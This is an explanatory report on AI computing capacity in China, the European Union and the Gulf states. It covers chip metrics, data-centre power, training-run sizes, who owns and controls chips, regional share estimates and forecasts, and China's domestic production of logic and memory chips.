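# AI computing capacity in China, the European Union and the Gulf states

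## What training and serving frontier models requires

AI computing capacity consists of the specialised processors that developers use to train AI models and run them for users, plus the buildings and electricity those processors need. A developer's ability to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, depends largely on how much of this capacity it can use. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits, finds more of them in the United States than in any other country. China, the European Union and the Gulf states (chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia) are also building capacity. Whether one of these regions could be home to a leading developer, or would only house chips for a developer based elsewhere, depends on how many chips it can obtain and power, and on who controls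 their use.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor built to perform the enormous number of multiplications and additions that AI requires, many of them at once. The American company Nvidia designed the chips that provide about two thirds of the AI computing now in use. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and China's Huawei (Ascend) also design AI chips. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022. The most expensive component is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and supplies it with data, and if it is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle.

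Frontier models are far too large for one chip, so operators use fast network links to join many chips into a cluster that can work on a single job. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains.

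An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of such racks. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are within about 10 km of each other, even if no network connects them. A site's total capacity may therefore exceed that of its largest cluster.

### Training and serving

Training is the computation that produces a model. In the first stage, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, repeating this for months. The chips split the work and must combine their results at every step, so one slow link can delay all of them. This stage mainly needs heavy arithmetic and a fast, reliable network. Developers usually train at one site because links between sites add points of failure, although spreading the work would let them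 use spare electricity in several places. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights to strengthen whatever led to high scores. Generating those attempts is the same work as answering users, so part of training now has the same hardware needs as serving.

Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users, and it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. It can work on thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must reread the weights from memory, along with stored intermediate results from the conversation so far. Because each token requires little arithmetic relative to the data read, decode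 speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor.

Data centres can serve frontier models from almost anywhere. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a frontier model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Driverless cars and video games may need closer data centres, but a site in Abu Dhabi can serve language models to users in Paris well. Developers can also use the same machines for training and serving. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for both.

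### Adding up unlike chips

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

The unit measures only arithmetic, so it can miss important differences between chips. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, has on paper 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but slightly more memory bandwidth. The times below are theoretical minimums for running a modest model for one user on each chip. The model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and needs about two operations per weight for each token.

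| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| H100e | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Decode of a 1,000-token answer | 21 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The H20 is nearly seven times slower than the H100 at reading the prompt and somewhat faster at writing the answer. It is a poor chip for first-stage training, which, like reading the prompt, requires a lot of arithmetic. Its advantage in writing answers shrinks in practice because operators serve many users at once, and the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In this simple model, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, though long conversations raise both numbers by adding to what the chip must read. Still,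 a count in H100e will understate what a fleet of H20s can do for users.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capacity for serving AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. H100e remains the best common unit available, but it is more useful for questions about training than about serving.

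### Two meanings of a megawatt

Companies and governments announce electrical power more often than chip counts. IT power is the capacity available to the computers. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, and for large AI sites it is 20–50% higher, usually about 30%. Actual consumption is lower than both, typically 60–80% of capacity, because some machines are idle or under repair.

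Confusing IT power with facility power can badly distort an estimate of computing capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 but did not specify which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI thinks it very probably meant IT power, which implies about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate falls to just over 1 million.

### The American yardstick

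The largest AI data centre known is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites:

| Site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
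| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

The amount of computing a gigawatt supports varies, even within one country. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Stargate Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. It uses many Trainium2 chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

The size of the leading sites is also increasing. In mid-2024 they held only about 100,000 H100e each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the record for IT power at a single site has since doubled every ten months. A region that announces a site the size of Colossus 2 for 2029 is therefore planning to match one that will be three years old by then.

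### How large a training run these sites allow

The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Suppose each H100e delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then 100,000 H100e yield

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

and all of Colossus 2 would yield about 4.6 × 10²⁷.

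The assumed speed is about 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and developers do much of the work in 16-bit numbers, which halves the peak. The assumed speed is about 40% of that 16-bit peak. Ninety days is fairly short for a training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The strongest assumption is that every chip works on the one job throughout, which at Colossus 2 would require several tenants to give up their chips.

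Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, provides a rough check by calculating how many such runs the largest site in December 2025 could complete in a month. At about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per run, more than 20 runs require over 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The method above gives 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations a month for the 470,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were at New Carlisle around that time, so the assumed speed looks reasonable.

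The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, which SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It used around 100,000 H100e, which at the assumed speed would have taken nearly five months, so that capacity was enough to train a frontier model in 2025. There is little evidence for 2026 because the leading American developers seldom publish such numbers. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4 to December 2026, the largest run would be near 5 × 10²⁷ operations, about what all of Colossus 2 could do in 90 days.

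Actual runs are probably smaller than that. Growth has been uneven. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training. A run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the size of Grok 4's, would occupy about 320,000 H100e for 90 days. That capacity is a reasonable minimum for a region that wants to train frontier models today, with Colossus 2 as a reasonable upper benchmark.

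### What a major AI lab uses

A major AI lab, meaning an organisation that trains frontier models and serves them to many users, needs more computing than a single training run requires. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve around a billion users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

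Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five best-equipped American labs used at the end of 2025, for all purposes:

| Lab | H100e, median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
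| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and other uses, such as choosing advertisements.

These figures are a year old, and the labs have grown fast. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggested another fourfold increase in computing. For OpenAI, that would mean around 7 million H100e. Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its yearly rate of spending is quadrupling.

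A developer with access to a million H100e would therefore have matched a leading American lab at the end of 2025, but would fall well short of OpenAI or Anthropic now. Developers can compete with less. Epoch AI (2026) counts the leading Chinese developers as frontier developers because of the quality of their models, although they have fewer chips. But a lab with fewer chips has less capacity for experiments and can serve fewer users.

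### Hosting, owning and controlling

A region hosts chips when they are on its territory, use its electricity and fall under its laws. The owner is the party that bought the chips and lists them as assets. Control is the power to decide what runs on them, including whether to move them from serving models to research or refuse a customer.

In the United States, the companies that own AI chips and those that use them are often different, and sometimes rivals. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the site's chips and SpaceXAI, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the developer Reflection as users. Anthropic also agreed in 2026 to rent all of the older Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use. Google, by contrast, owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but its own lab probably used less than half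 of them. A region can evidently have many chips but no major AI lab, or a major lab that owns hardly any chips.

Renting computing capacity leaves a lab exposed to its suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply Anthropic and compete with it, could put their own computing needs first. They may also learn enough about its business to help their own strategy. Anthropic has responded with long leases on data centres that outside partners will equip and run for it. The leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years and give Anthropic more control over the machines without requiring it to buy them.

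Some arrangements give a lab income but no control over the chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and until April 2026 it paid OpenAI a share of the revenue, but OpenAI could not reassign those chips to research. Counting those chips would raise the estimate of OpenAI's computing capacity by perhaps a quarter.

Governments also have power over chips that cross borders. The US government requires an export licence before a company may ship controlled chips to certain buyers or countries, and it can attach conditions about who uses them. The host government can tax the site, regulate it or shut it down. If an American cloud company owns the chips in a Gulf data centre and an American lab rents them all, the Gulf state is little more than a host. A French developer with a secure ten-year lease on a million H100e in Sweden would be in a much stronger position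 to run a major lab, even though it didn't own the chips and they weren't in France.

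## How much AI computing capacity each region has

The United States has 70% to 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. Europe has about 5%, and the Gulf states have little so far compared with what they have announced. No organisation keeps a complete register of AI chips, so researchers infer these shares from company accounts, trade records, satellite images and news reports.

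The results differ partly because each method misses some chips and partly because the methods measure different things. When ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents chips in Johor, Malaysia, from the American company Oracle, those chips count as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

### Counting by owner

One way to estimate computing capacity is from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate how much each of them buys, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI raised the share of Nvidia's sales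 it attributes to Meta from about 11% to about 13% because Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025.

The evidence on Chinese buyers is more direct, because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market and reported revenue from them. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers, since it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so it misses those from smaller Chinese chipmakers.

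Ownership data are of little use for measuring capacity in Europe and the Gulf, because they list a French company's chips under "Other" and count chips that Microsoft runs in Sweden as Microsoft's. Sales data also include chips that are not yet in use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that it can take weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data centre.

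China's share of ownership is 5% in H100e but about 11% in gigawatts of electrical power. The gigawatt figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario project about Europe's future with AI, and uses the same Epoch AI data as the H100e figure. The two percentages imply that Chinese-owned chips do only about 40% as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as other chips. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, and Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance much more than its power draw. Comparing gigawatts therefore overstates China's computing capacity, but it works well enough for Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware.

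### Counting by location

Import records show where chips go, regardless of who owns them. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining the processor to its memory, so researchers can trace shipments from there, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. Epoch AI adds China's domestic production to the customs data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving roughly 18% for all other countries, including those in Europe and the Gulf.

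The American share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, 何 reports. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, which means the average chip there has about half the arithmetic capacity of the average chip elsewhere.

Trade codes in customs data are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, as the World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade flows, warns about its own figures. Many chips also pass through a third country for assembly into servers, and traders may misdeclare them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. The gap also shows that import records can include chips that sellers' accounts assign to another country.

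Satellite images give the best evidence about individual sites but are a poor basis for regional totals. In July 2026 Epoch AI's database covered more than 60 large data centres, operating or under construction, with about 12 million H100e in total. That was about 27% of the AI computing deployed worldwide, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Only three of the sites were in China. Such a database understates the capacity of regions that spread their chips over many medium-sized buildings or whose sites are harder to identify.

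The oldest method is to list known clusters. Epoch AI compiled over 500 of them from news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists, but has since replaced the list with its site database. Epoch AI estimates that the list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The public version omits the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers. People still quote the list's shares. For example, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses it to state that almost three quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China had about 15%.

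The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in this list as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. That is reasonable for the amount of computing, but the list could still overstate China's share. It missed at least 80% of the world's capacity, and it may have missed proportionally more in America than in China. The later estimates, which start from total chip sales or shipments, suggest that it did.

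| Method | United States | China | Counts by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, spring 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | location |
| Chip sales, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | owner |
| Customs and domestic production, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | location |

### Adding up China's chips

The most detailed public estimate for China comes from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in 2026, it counted the chips that reach Chinese users through four channels:

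| Channel | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Almost half of the legally bought computing comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Huawei made 1.25 million of the domestic chips, equivalent in computing capacity to about 700,000 H100s, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller firms made the rest. ChinaTalk is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report revenue, and least confident about rentals, which few companies disclose.

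The range for China's total is too wide because its ends are the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would be at either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from smuggling and rentals.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* approached the question from demand. A different writer estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and how many chips that work requires, and the two compared results only after finishing. The calculation goes as follows:

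1. Serving all users, including businesses, recommendation systems and government surveillance, keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips deployed for serving are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If each training chip works 2,336 hours a year, that needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The minimum fleet is therefore about 558,000 H100e. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work at a given moment, so the whole fleet is 558,000 ÷ 0.20, or 2.8 million.

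The close match with the supply-side total is weak evidence that either estimate is right. The 20% comes from conversations and common estimates, and the plausible range of 10–30% gives totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Steps 2 and 3 already enlarge the fleet to allow for chips that are waiting for requests or sitting between training runs, and the 20% allows for them again. Applying the 20% only to chips at work (237,000 for serving and an average of about 34,000 for training) gives a total nearer 1.4 million. ChinaTalk says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

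China's government also publishes totals in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second). According to an official speech cited by a reader responding to ChinaTalk, the country's AI computing capacity reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. That equals 0.8 million H100e if the figure refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit operations. The higher number is more likely because Chinese agencies usually state AI computing capacity in 16-bit operations.

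### Why the estimates for China differ

Most of the disagreement disappears when one adds ChinaTalk's channels one at a time and divides by the world total of about 20 million H100e that it takes from Epoch AI:

| What counts as China's | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought foreign chips and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| … plus other Chinese companies' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
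| … plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| … plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row covers the same channels as Epoch AI's ownership estimate of just over 5%. The third row covers everything physically in China, as the import estimate of about 10% is meant to. If the official total is in 16-bit operations, it falls between the second and third rows, which makes sense if some owners of smuggled chips don't report them.

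Epoch AI also estimates more smuggling than ChinaTalk does, at 660,000 H100e through 2025. Using that estimate raises the third row to about 2 million H100e, or 10%. The evidence therefore best supports an estimate of around 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025, plus about a million more that Chinese companies could use in other countries.

China's total is small for a country with many AI developers. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about as much computing capacity at the time as all of China, including its rented chips. China's capacity must also serve recommendation systems, surveillance, universities and companies that don't work on frontier models. Still, one developer would need only about a sixth of the chips inside China to reach the 320,000 H100e that a frontier training run requires.

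Countries with the same total computing capacity may differ in their ability to train frontier models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries, each with capacity equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, concentrated in a handful of well-connected data centres. The second has about 7 million chips, only 50,000 of them the newest, spread over several clusters. The second country's chips must exchange data over slow links far more often, and most of them cannot do the 4-bit arithmetic that roughly doubles the speed of Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell. ChinaTalk concludes that the second country could not train the next generation of frontier models.

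China resembles the second country in some ways. Its roughly 2.75 million H20s and Huawei chips amount to only 0.9 million H100e. But its leading developers do train models close to the frontier. They can reserve their H800s, smuggled Blackwells and rented chips for training and use weaker ones to serve users. Excluding the weaker chips leaves fewer than 2 million of China's 2.8 million H100e for the most demanding work, and much of that capacity is smuggled or located abroad.

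### Europe

The Europe 2031 project estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, down from 6–7% in early 2025. The project built a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, and expects those in operation to total about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

"Europe" here includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share is lower. Most of Europe's current capacity is in the Nordic countries, including a significant amount in Norway.

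The 5% figure may already be out of date. Europe 2031 puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate the world would have about 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and Europe's 2 gigawatts would be 3% of it. Either the database misses much of Europe's capacity, which its compilers accept is possible, or Europe is losing share faster than the 5% figure suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a region that only doubles its purchases each year loses share.

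Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy reached a similar view by looking at the largest sites. In June 2026 they found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus (now 818,000 H100e). The comparison leaves out smaller and unreported sites, so Europe's total could still be a million H100e or somewhat more. But a developer that wanted 320,000 H100e in Europe for one training run would need a large share of the major sites' capacity, and would have to get it from several owners in several countries.

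### The Gulf states

The firmest public numbers for the Gulf are American export approvals. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A chip of that generation equals about 2.5 H100e, so each approval covers up to roughly 88,000 H100e. Together they cover up to about 175,000 H100e, or just under 1% of the world total at the end of 2025.

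These figures are limits on what two companies may buy, and don't show how many chips have arrived. They also exclude any chips that American cloud companies install in the Gulf under their own licences. Neither company's allowance would be enough for a frontier training run today.

The announced plans are far larger. Europe 2031 lists a 5-gigawatt project in the UAE and three in Saudi Arabia totaling 3.5 gigawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the 70,000 approved chips would need only about 150 megawatts, less than 2% of the 8.5 gigawatts announced. The Gulf's future share therefore depends almost entirely on chips that these approvals do not cover.

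### Forecast shares for 2031

Europe 2031 also forecasts how the world's capacity will be divided if policies stay roughly as they are. Its forecast for the world total in 2031 is about 370 gigawatts, more than ten times the total at the start of 2026.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Approximate gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | 255 |
| China | 15% | 56 |
| Europe | slightly above 5% | 21 |
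| Rest of the world, including the Gulf | 11% | 41 |

Europe 2031 based its world total on a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It lowered that forecast because it predicts a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390–430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, so 370 gigawatts is physically possible but close to the limit.

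The regional shares are less certain. The forecast of 21 gigawatts for Europe assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced. If they do, Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall as other regions build faster. France would have 37% of European capacity by 2031, and Norway and Germany would have 9% each. Delays are common in projects of this size, and a two-year delay would remove most of the temporary gain in Europe's share.

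China's 15% comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project and is a share of electrical power. If Chinese-owned chips still did only 40% as much arithmetic per watt as others, 15% of the power would provide less than 7% of the computing. The American figure is what remains after subtracting the other three, so errors in any of them also affect it.

Europe 2031 lists about 24 gigawatts of very large announced projects in the rest of the world, from India and South Korea to Canada and Brazil. The rest of the world's 11% share requires about 41 gigawatts, so it also depends on many projects that are not on the list. If the UAE and Saudi Arabia completed all 8.5 gigawatts they have on the list, they would have a little over 2% of world capacity, less than half of Europe's share. Their capacity could still matter more to a single developer than that share suggests, because 5 gigawatts in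 one place is much easier to use for training than the same amount spread over a continent.

In a second scenario, European governments decide in 2026 to pursue 15% of world capacity by 2031, or about 55 gigawatts. Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031, because large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 assumes that world chip production would stay the same, so other regions would receive fewer chips. The US share of world capacity would fall by about nine percentage points and China's by about one and a half. Most of Europe's gain would therefore have to come from American companies choosing to build there, or from Europe using its position in the chip supply chain to obtain more American chips.

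## How China makes its own AI chips

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, but many of them have contained foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found logic from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. US export rules prohibit both kinds of sale. As its stock of foreign parts runs out, Huawei has to rely on two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC for logic and CXMT for memory. Memory is scarcer and will probably limit China's output until about 2028.

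### Printing the logic die

Chip factories print circuits layer by layer onto wafers, discs of silicon 30 cm across, by projecting light through patterned masks. They then cut each wafer into rectangular dies. The logic die does the chip's arithmetic, and it can do more if the factory fits more transistors onto each square millimetre.

Export controls keep the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest layers out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC uses older machines whose longer-wavelength light cannot print such fine lines in one exposure, so it splits the pattern for a layer across several masks and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the wafers cost more and fewer of the dies work.

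SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase its transistor density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay roughly twice SMIC's through 2030.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor also uses SMIC's N+3 process, so teardowns of it give some independent evidence about SMIC. *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that some of its wires are closer together than those in a chip made with Intel's advanced 18A process. But *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the processor is still well behind its global rivals in efficiency, which matters more in a data centre.

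### Die size and yield

The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one. If a process leaves D defects per square millimetre, a die of area A works with probability

yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, an older phone processor of 137 mm², and assumes a yield of 70%. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The same defect rate gives these results for larger dies, ignoring incomplete ones at the edge of the wafer:

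| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% | 11 |

The Ascend 910C and its successor, the 950, each contain two logic dies. On these assumptions, one wafer supplies about 31 Ascend 950s but only nine 910Cs, which is probably why Huawei made the new dies so much smaller. SMIC doesn't publish its yields. For large dies, they may well be higher than assumed here, because chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

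Smaller dies also do less arithmetic. The 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, compared with about 0.8 for the older 910C. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) notes this drop and suggests that SMIC might have made few or none of the 910Cs. TSMC certainly made many of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. They expected Huawei to use them up by mid-2026.

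### How much logic SMIC can make

Patel and colleagues of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that SMIC was no longer what held Huawei back. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre-class and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative.

The yields in the table above support their argument. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 (1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs). If SMIC made every die and a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would need around 100,000 wafers that year. That is about 8,000 a month, or 14% of SMIC's estimated capacity for such chips.

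Designers other than Huawei may still be limited more by SMIC's capacity than by memory. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that manufacturing capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's attempt to replace Nvidia than design skill is. It compares manufacturing with design, not with memory, so its argument is compatible with SemiAnalysis's. SMIC also has to make phone processors on the same lines, so a small company without a guaranteed allocation could run short of logic dies while Huawei waits for memory.

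SMIC's results contain little information about these lines. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) described SMIC as the only 7-nanometre-class foundry in China and reported that it was running at 93.7% of capacity. By the third quarter the figure had reached 97.3% (张, 2026, *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩*). These percentages cover the whole company, which can process the equivalent of 1.12 million 20 cm wafers a month. By that measure, 60,000 large wafers count as 135,000, or only 12% of the total. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the quarter's unexpected growth to AI-related products such as power chips, controllers and specialty memory (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

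SMIC is still expanding, although its capital spending fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter to $1.09 billion in the third. Zhao warned that late equipment deliveries could disrupt the year's spending, but not SMIC's planned expansion. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues thought these might together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but there is no public evidence yet that they do.

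### Memory from CXMT

To make HBM, a manufacturer takes ordinary memory dies (DRAM), thins them, runs copper connections vertically through them and bonds eight or twelve into a stack. Dies can crack or warp during these steps, and one bad die or bond can ruin the stack.

CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is still learning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its eight-layer HBM3 belongs to a generation that Nvidia's H100 already used. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) model this product with a 35% yield for the dies and a 70% yield for stacking, which gives a combined yield of about 25%.

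CXMT also has a strong commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has pushed DRAM prices so high that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026. The prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they think the government will press the company to make more.

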